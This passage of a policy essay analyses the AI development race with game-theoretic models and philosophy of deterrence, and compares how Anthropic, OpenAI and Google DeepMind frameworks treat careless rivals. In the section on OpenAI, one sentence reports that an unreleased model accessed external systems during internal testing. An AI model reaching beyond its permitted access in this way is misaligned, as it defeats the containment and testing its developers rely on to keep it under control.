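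Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses an analogy to explain how developers could end up racing when they would all rather not. Two tenants who like candles share a house that may be made of extremely flammable materials. Neither would light a candle if he lived alone. But if the other tenant will light one anyway, holding back won't save the house, so each might as well enjoy a candle too. Conitzer finds this equilibrium crazy, since leaving the candles unlit is the obvious place to start. His best guess is that the tenants reached it gradually. They used to light tiny, harmless candles, and when the shops began to sell only enormous ones, each still expected the other to carry on. Companies that have competed for years over weaker AI may likewise expect each other to go on competing.

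There is also some evidence that rivals are less committed than the argument assumes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. This is what stag hunters would say, although a company gives up little by saying it while everyone else is still racing.

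Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it far from clear that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing. China could still be racing in secret, or could start later.

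The assumption that at least one rival will race is more likely to be right when there are many rivals. If a developer gives each of nine rivals a 90 percent chance of holding back, and their choices are independent, the chance that all nine will hold back is only 39 percent.

### Whether waiting changes the risk

Tan also says that a developer who waits does not change the likelihood of a catastrophe. But elsewhere in his model, the chance of safety rises with the time spent on research before deployment. The two claims are consistent only if the rival would deploy at once, and just as unsafely, whenever the developer waited.

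Suppose instead that the rival, with nobody left to beat, would take longer and raise the chance of safety from 50 to 60 percent. Going first then adds ten percentage points to the risk, so the harm from a catastrophe, D, no longer cancels out. The developer should go first only for a prize above 40 if D is 100, and only for one above 220 if D is 1,000. When waiting did not change the risk, the threshold was 20 in both cases.

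Fudenberg and Koh analyse a race between two firms that choose how fast to develop their AI, while safety research advances independently at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit. They can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with the safety research.

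In the simplest version, the hazard rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

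| Hazard rate | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

Here a greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because the firm in front determines how dangerous the situation is. If it slows down, both firms are safer until the other catches up, so its marginal effect, q, is positive even if its rival never slows down. When the hazard rate is above the upper cutoff, that temporary safety is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up.

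In the middle range, a firm loses by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing too. Both firms would do better if they slowed down together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm whose progress stays hidden until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the rival notices soon enough.

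The cancellation also depends on a second builder adding no risk of his own. Conitzer tests this with a game about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Starting such a process gains a player 1, and each process threatens both players with an expected loss of r. With r = 1.5, player A's payoffs are:

| | The two risks add up | The second process adds no risk |
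|---|---|---|
| Both start it | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only A starts it | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only B starts it | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither starts it | 0 | 0 |

If the risks add together, A does better to refrain whatever B does. If they don't, the game is a stag hunt, and A should start the process if B is going to. Conitzer thinks the stag hunt is closer to an argument he has heard for going ahead, that the other side will do it anyway, so "we might as well do it too and at least get the benefits".

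The truth probably lies between the two columns, as he says. Once B has started, A gains 1 by joining but takes on whatever risk the second process adds, the familiar comparison of a benefit with q times the loss. With r = 1.5, joining is worthwhile if the second process adds less than two thirds as much risk as the first. With r = 30, it would have to add less than one thirtieth as much.

The forum post's game changes in the same way if the loser's AI could also cause doom, a possibility raised in a comment below the post. The post itself assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. Suppose that doom is again nine times as bad as winning is good, and that two AIs would each have an independent chance p of causing it. If p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 10 and 11 percent the game is still a stag hunt, but above that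 a selfish player no longer needs assurance that his rival will pause too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. If so, an extra competitor adds its own risk and can also make the others less careful.

### When a moratorium is in each state's interest

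Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two selfish states would each choose to pause. They give a safe win a value of 1 and let C be the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence on the same scale. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses and wins has none. But pausing slows a state down. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but if only one pauses, the other's chance can rise to 82 percent.

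There are two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state will pause if its rival does, so a mutual moratorium is stable. Above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. For equally capable states, their formulas give these figures:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
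| Loser keeps 30 percent of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a moratorium is stable once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could cause extinction will probably put C well above 1.6. Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds, because racing is then less certain to bring victory.

Tan's developers would never hold back against a rival who was sure to deploy. The right-hand column differs because "pausing" in this model means taking every precaution, and a state that pauses can still win. Against a racing rival, it has an 18 percent chance of winning with a safe AI, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. If it had no chance of winning, the risk would be 15 percent whatever it did, so C would cancel out and racing would always be better, as in Tan's model.

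A mutual pause is also unusually attractive here because one of the two states still eventually gets a safe superintelligence. If a moratorium meant that neither state ever built one, C would have to be above 5.7 rather than 1.6 in the winner-takes-all case. The forum post's formula also gives 5.7 for a 15 percent risk.

Unequal states are harder to restrain. Suppose one of two states would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. People seem to respond to their position in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a simplified race choose unsafe development because of the level of risk, their attitude to risk or their place in the race. It found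 that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe development.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and they point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a victory. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account of the same research from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they acknowledge that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to benefit from racing. They also accept that a lack of trust and verification could prevent a moratorium even if both sides wanted one.

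### The case for racing

People who favour racing usually start by claiming that AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. AI that can do research would speed up AI development, so a lead of a few months could become an overwhelming lead in weapons and industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is said to have influenced American policy, wrote that being months behind could mean being "permanently left behind". He feared that an authoritarian state would use such a lead to make its rule permanent, and said that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

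Deterrence doesn't obviously help. In a 2026 post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hunter Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if another country uses its own. People who fear AGI think that building it amounts to using it. A country that has kept its promise not to build AGI has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeds.

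Defenders of racing also doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement. Aschenbrenner says that "breakout" is too easy, because each side would be tempted to race ahead and would fear that the other was about to do the same. Ash thinks compliance would be nearly impossible to enforce. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, partly agree. They expect that better algorithms will in the long run let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors with far less to look for.

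Finally, racing might make the outcome safer. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, while a country that was only just ahead could not. Safety researchers may also need advanced AI to study and to help with their research, so slowing AI development could slow their work too. And if AGI can be made safe, delaying it might also delay cures for diseases.

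This is a serious argument, and it doesn't require anyone to think that doom is unlikely. Ash says deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent, but under the forum post's formula, that would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good. The threshold in that formula also doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose.

But the worse losing would be, the more a side has to trust its rival before it should pause. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 percent, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause too. If losing is as bad as doom, that threshold rises to 80 percent. Someone who thinks an authoritarian victory would be as bad as doom, and doesn't think inspectors could ever make him 80 percent sure that the rival will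 pause, can accept that the race is a stag hunt and still conclude that his country should race.

The developer doesn't regard the shared disaster as settled, and he is trying to prevent a different one, his rival's victory. His reasoning therefore differs from the "might as well" argument.

### Objections to racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply that racing is against a country's own interests, even if AGI is close and extremely powerful. They question whether being first would bring dominance. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one would be hard to keep while rivals can steal a company's models or sabotage its data centres. If AI improved itself fast enough to create a large lead, that speed would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control.

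They also argue that defenders of racing underestimate the danger by concentrating on whether AI will do what its makers intend. Solving that problem wouldn't stop a small group from using AGI to seize power, a nuclear state from attacking a rival that was about to get AGI, or companies and governments from gradually handing over decisions to machines because their competitors had. People need time to agree on laws and build institutions, and developing AI faster doesn't give them that time.

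Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, and learning that a model is dangerous does little good if competition keeps its developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

Rendall and colleagues respond more directly to the idea of a healthy lead. They argue that a lead would help only if China let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and the American government then used its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help an aspiring dictator inside the United States.

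Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in a table of payoffs. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and then lower the value of racing to reflect these objections.

| | Rival doesn't race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 3 (originally 4) | 1 (originally 2) |
| Don't race | 3 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true, since racing is no better if the rival doesn't race. But it is no worse either, and it is better by 1 if the rival does race, so on these figures a cautious country would still race. What their case needs is the further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If the rival is certain to race when provoked, then holding back is better as long as there is less than a two-thirds chance that he will race unprovoked. (They intend the numbers only as a ranking, so this is an illustration.)

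A government that sees its rival racing may plausibly conclude that it has to race too and that mutual restraint is no longer possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that believing in a race could bring one about, just as believing that a bank will fail can make it fail. They think cooperation, and perhaps carefully limited deterrence, could make a rival less likely to race.

These objections don't address what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. That is the case in which Tan's result holds, so the objections don't refute it. They do show that a country could bring that situation about by racing.

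### The developer who thinks itself safer

Some developers say they have to go first because their rivals would be more dangerous. Tan mentions Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples. Let the developer's own chance of deploying safely be π₁ and its rival's be π₂, and suppose that the loser gets nothing. The advantage of leading over following is then

π₁V − c + D(π₁ − π₂)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". The size of the catastrophe doesn't cancel in this term, and a larger one makes the developer keener to go first. Suppose that deploying costs 10, as before, and that a developer puts its own chance of safety at 50 percent and its rival's at 40. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the premium is 10, which covers the cost of deploying, so the developer would go first even for a worthless prize. If the loss would be 1,000, the premium is 100, so the developers who fear AI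 most may have the strongest reason to race.

The reasoning is valid if the figures are right, but two rivals can't both be safer than each other. If each believes it is the safer one, both will deploy sooner than they otherwise would, and at least one will be wrong. The first to deploy is also likely to be the one that most overrates its own safety. Since people tend to judge evidence in their own favour, a company should want an outsider's opinion before relying on a difference of ten percentage points.

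The safer developer may also lose its advantage during the race. If it has to skip tests to stay in front, and its chance of safety falls from 50 to 40 percent, it is no safer than the rival it set out to beat. Katja Grace made a similar point in TIME in 2023, when she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else in the crowd.

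This argument differs from "might as well" because it holds only if the developer would lower the risk, and it holds even if there is no prize. The two arguments also lead to different choices when circumstances change. If the prize is 60 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, deploying is worth −30 to a developer with a 50 percent chance of safety. A developer who sincerely wanted to lower the risk would therefore stop if the rival gave up for good. If the rival turned out to be the safer of the two, at 60 percent, and a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, that developer should let the rival go first unless the prize was above 220. A developer who believed that the disaster would happen whichever of them deployed would have no reason to ask which was safer.

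## Promises to stop and the difficulty of keeping them

A developer that is willing to stop if its rivals do can promise them that it will. If they believe it and promise the same, they can all stop, which is the good outcome in a stag hunt. But a developer that gains by making a promise today may gain by breaking it next year, and its rivals know that. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise would help all parties but at least one of them will later have reason to break it.

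### The danger line

Suppose lab A is slightly ahead of lab B. A promises to stop if its AI reaches a danger line, beyond which A might lose control of it. B hears the promise and decides whether to race or hold back. The possible results are:

- B races. The two labs scramble for the lead, which is worth 1 to each.
- B holds back, and A reaches the line.
  - A stops. This is worth 3 to each.
  - A goes on. This is worth 4 to A and 0 to B.

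At the line, A gets 4 by going on and 3 by stopping, so a selfish A goes on. B can work this out in advance. B would then get 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so B races. Each lab ends up with 1, although each would have had 3 if B could have relied on A's word.

If B thinks A will keep its promise with probability k, holding back is worth 3k, so B should hold back whenever k is above one third.

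A could also arrange to be punished for going on. If the punishment reduced its payoff by 2, A would get 2 by going on and 3 by stopping, so it would stop. B would see this and hold back, and A would end up with 3 instead of 1 without being punished. A selfish lab should therefore want somebody to have the power to punish it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his freedom to choose.

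If nobody can punish A for breaking its word, A might simply resolve to keep it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can do that, and have argued about it mostly in connection with nuclear war.

### Retaliating after deterrence has failed

A government threatens to answer any nuclear attack with one of its own. Suppose an attack would do the country 100 units of harm, and retaliating would add another 10 through fallout and more strikes. Without the threat, the chance of an attack is 50 percent, so the expected harm is 50 units. With the threat, the chance falls to 5 percent, and the expected harm is 0.05 × 110 = 5.5 units. Making the threat is clearly worthwhile. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating will kill millions of civilians, do the country another 10 units of harm and prevent nothing.

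In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka argued that in such cases it could be right to intend to retaliate, because the intention would probably prevent a terrible war, even though retaliating would be wrong. Many moral philosophers had assumed that it is always wrong to intend a wrong act. Kavka replied that an intention can have good effects separate from the effects of the act.

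He then pointed out that a fully rational and good leader couldn't form this intention, because he would know that he would have no good reason to act on it when the time came. To protect his country, he would first have to make himself a worse person. Kavka later gave a milder example. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and any payment will arrive before the afternoon. It seems impossible to form the intention, because you know that when the afternoon comes you will have no reason to drink. Lab A has much the same difficulty when it tries to resolve to stop.

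David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that if it was rational to adopt the plan, it is rational to carry it out. The government knew there was a 5 percent chance that it would be attacked and have to retaliate, and it took into account how bad that would be when it judged the plan to be the best available. Someone who reconsiders every act when the moment arrives can't sincerely make such plans, and will do worse than someone who can.

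Derek Parfit and David Lewis thought that the merits of a plan don't carry over to the acts it requires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit borrows a case from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man says and does while drugged is irrational. Similarly, Parfit would say that a government might be rational to turn itself into one that retaliates, but irrational when it retaliates.

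Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), likewise judged the intention and the act separately. He also doubted that real governments face Kavka's problem. An enemy facing thousands of missiles can't be sure that nobody will fire them, so the missiles deter him whatever their owner secretly intends.

Parfit and Lewis seem to be right about a threat that has failed. It can no longer do any good, and a leader who retaliates can't name anything he will achieve. Gauthier later gave up this part of his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that an agent should go on with a plan only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. The retaliating government fails this test, since it loses 110 and would have lost at most 100 without the threat. Lab A passes if B has held back, since A gets 3 by stopping and would have got 1 without its promise. Parfit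 could still reply that A would get 4 by breaking its word.

The two cases differ more morally. Nobody can complain that a government has failed to carry out a threat to kill civilians. But if A goes on, B has a serious complaint, because it trusted A and got 0 when it could have had 1 by racing.

### Being known to take what seems lost

The dispute applies to restraint too. Suppose a fishing crew will get 5 from a stock if it survives, and can get 1 by stripping it once it is beyond saving. If the other crews know that this crew strips any stock that seems lost, the stock has a 50 percent chance of surviving. If they know that this crew never does so, the chance is 70 percent. A policy of restraint is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to the crew, and a policy of stripping is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.

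Once the stock really is beyond saving, the crew loses 1 and gains nothing by holding back. On his 1984 view, Gauthier would still tell the crew to leave the fish alone. Parfit would say that stripping the stock is now the rational choice for a selfish crew. On his later view, Gauthier would agree, because the plan has failed. This supports the "might as well" argument, but only to a limited extent. Parfit and Gauthier, on both his earlier and later views, would agree that before anyone knew how the stock would fare, the crew would have done better to be known as one that didn't accept the argument.

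A reputation for stripping whatever seems lost does its damage through what other people expect. Take the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which a player should hold back if he thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other will. Suppose a survey of the fish stock is bad. Crew B thinks the fish would recover if both crews held back, but it knows that crew A strips whatever seems lost, and it sees a 70 percent chance that A will find the survey hopeless. That leaves less than a one-third chance that A will hold back, so B should start stripping the stock at once, even if neither crew yet believes the fish are lost. When A sees B's nets, it will take them as proof that they are.

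When an AI founder says in public that the technology is coming whatever he does, and that he would rather be part of it, he is also telling his rivals to expect him to keep building it.

Lewis's point about missiles doesn't help here because a promise has to be believed, whereas a threat can work even as a vague possibility. A one-in-ten chance of nuclear war is enough to deter almost anyone, but the same chance that lab A will stop doesn't reassure lab B, which needs more than one in three.

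### With conditions and without

The simplest promise A can make is to stop at the line whatever anyone else does. If B believes it, B can no longer say that A will go ahead anyway. If B was racing only for fear of being left behind, it can then stop too. But a rival that wants to win regardless will take the lead that A gives up, and A may then find the promise too hard to keep. If A withdraws it, people will take that as evidence that nobody can stop, and they may be more fatalistic than if A had never promised.

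A promise to stop if the others do is a much smaller sacrifice, since A gives up nothing unless they stop too. But two labs can both make and keep this promise and still go on racing, because each is waiting for the other. Each can truthfully say that the situation is lost given what the other is doing, but not that it is lost for everyone. They could save it by both stopping, which each has promised to do if the other does.

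A lot also depends on what a lab does when it can't tell whether the others have stopped. With perfect information, "we'll stop unless we know that you're going on" and "we'll go on unless we know that you've stopped" lead to the same behavior. If the labs work in secret, everyone stops under the first rule and nobody does under the second.

With outside enforcement, B only has to expect that a government will punish A for going on, and doesn't have to trust A. A company that expects all its competitors to be treated the same way has little reason to think that the race can't be stopped. Some developers want this enforcement, as the decision tree predicts. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on such calls from OpenAI in September 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among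 the labs with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier.

A government has its own commitment problem. Its threat to shut down a leading company works only if the company expects the government to follow through, just as a promise to protect elephants works only if ivory traders believe it. The government also can't punish labs in other countries.

### Anthropic's promises

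The leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which cover their most advanced models. Each framework lists dangerous abilities that the models might acquire and the safeguards the company intends to have in place by then. All three frameworks discussed here deal in some way with rivals that develop the same abilities without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

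Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still included a promise to pause training in some circumstances until security was good enough. But a footnote allowed for an exception if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If the rival's actions also posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk itself. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

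The footnote is a cautious version of the "might as well" argument. Anthropic assumed that its marginal effect, q, would be small, not zero. Whether q is small enough depends on how much is at stake.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's plans for itself, which apply whatever its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company plans, for example, to maintain its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. It writes of the more demanding industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

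An appendix lists three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic will do. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically sped up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
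| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments of this kind | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a careless competitor that is close behind or already ahead, the situation people usually have in mind when they make the "might as well" argument. Anthropic makes no promise to stop in that case. It says it would strongly consider a pause in situations the table doesn't cover, and according to its change log, it added a clarification in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But a company's freedom to stop gives its rivals very little assurance that it will.

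Some checks limit how Anthropic can use the excuse. If it thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' AI poses risks anyway, it must explain in a published report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, must both approve the report.

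### Why Anthropic changed them

Anthropic's main reason is that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

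Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the rewrite. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the later requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

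Anthropic's story is very close to lab A's. Anthropic writes that it recognised in 2023 that one company might not be able to implement the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them. They weren't, and Anthropic changed its promise before those safeguards were required. In its defence, a company that openly withdraws a promise it doesn't expect to keep is more honest than one that waits and breaks it, or that quietly redefines the requirements to make them easy to meet. Anthropic considered redefining them but decided against it. It had also kept the earlier part of its promise by putting stronger safeguards in place in May 2025. But a competitor deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's restraint would have learned that its promises may change when they become burdensome.

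The rewrite also reversed the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, the safeguards applied unless a rival was known to be going ahead without them. Under version 3.4, the commitment to delay applies only if Anthropic has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or being careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in, and in those cases the old rule favoured stopping, while the new one leaves the decision open.

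### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025, with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may then make the change only if

- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
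- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks.

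When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions don't apply to this judgement, so a careless rival could affect the outcome without any public announcement.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. During the pause, it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. Version 2 of the framework included an expectation that OpenAI would update it before any model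 reached the "Critical" level of danger. OpenAI was still preparing that update two weeks before it announced, in *Path to Astra*, that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity.

The pause was temporary, and OpenAI has said that it hurt the company's competitive position. But it is evidence against the claim that no company in a race can ever risk stopping by itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, went further and argued that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any training run of this kind. The company was still working on a framework to turn this into a rule.

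Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) makes rivals a routine consideration in judging risk. The company can find the risk of releasing a model acceptable partly because other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, so its own release would add little risk. The framework also recommends levels of security against theft for developers' models, but the company can accept a lower level if its security matches that of similar models elsewhere. It says these recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them.

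For models that could automate AI research, Google DeepMind doesn't list rivals' weak safeguards among its examples of reasons to accept a release, but the comparison with other companies' security still applies. Google DeepMind requires safeguards on how people use a model only for releasing it or for risky uses inside the company, not for developing it further.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced a lower set of thresholds for less extreme risks, a stronger security standard and a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin. It also objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

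| | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a careless rival matters | Anthropic makes no commitment to match its recommendations for the industry | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Google DeepMind may count its own added risk as low and accept weaker security |
| Limit on how far it can go | Its own company plans still apply | Must stay more protective than the rival | Added risk must be acceptable, and security adequate |
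| Public explanation | In a risk report, if the excuse is part of the case | Required for a formal change | Not among the conditions |
| Who approves | Board and Trust, if the excuse plays a major role | OpenAI's leadership | An internal governance body |

These rules don't let careful companies undercut each other forever, but they give only a little protection, because the least careful company can set the minimum for everyone else. If every company followed OpenAI's rule except one that took no precautions, the others could lower their safeguards towards that company's level, though never below it.

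The requirement that a change not meaningfully increase the risk also has a weakness. Suppose a careless developer creates a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and four others then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each of the four can say that its contribution is small compared with the existing danger, but together they have added two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths.

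### Checking that others have stopped

The conditional promises would be worth more if the companies could see what their rivals were doing. Suppose lab B could inspect lab A and catch it crossing the line early enough to start racing again, so that both would get 1. If B caught A half the time, going on would be worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 to A, while stopping is worth 3, so A would stop even without a penalty. With these payoffs, B would only need to catch A more than one time in three. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect, but they have to be more reliable when the gain from cheating is larger.

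In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an inspector who finds one still has to work out what its computers are doing.

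Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports, but requires a review only in certain cases, such as when the public version of a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. Reviewers can check whether Anthropic's account is sound, but not what a competitor is doing in secret.

The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of an OpenAI proposal, the company wants developers to show that their safeguards work before they go past a series of agreed limits. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to tell when a model reaches a limit. It has left open where the first limit should be and how a developer would pass the check. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing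 2.0' Problem* reports that Sam Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that getting every leading developer to agree will be hard.

### The talks between the United States and China

Governments have started to talk about AI, but their public statements are mostly vague. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that China, in its account, mentioned keeping AI "always under human control".

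The most specific agreement is the least well documented. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026).

Even if both governments meant everything their officials described, neither would have to slow down. A country can keep a human in charge of its weapons and still build more powerful AI as fast as it likes. The incident channel could be more useful than it sounds, since each side could learn about accidents that might change its mind about the risk, but neither could use it to check whether the other has stopped.

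In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the United States could regulate its own companies first, without waiting for a treaty, and try to extend the rules abroad later. They expect this to slow China down too, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from American models and less American research they could steal. If they are right, an American developer who says that China will reach the same point just as soon without him is underestimating his own industry's contribution to China's progress.

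## Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Suppose the American developer is right that China would reach the same point just as soon without him. He can then argue that his work isn't wrong, because the same harm would occur if he refrained. This is the no-difference argument, which arms dealers often make too. It supports step 3 of the "might as well" argument, that continuing adds a benefit and no harm, and it relies on premise 4, that such an act is morally permissible. A critic can look for harm the developer has overlooked, or can say that taking part is wrong even if it adds no harm.

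### The weapons scientist and the bean bandits

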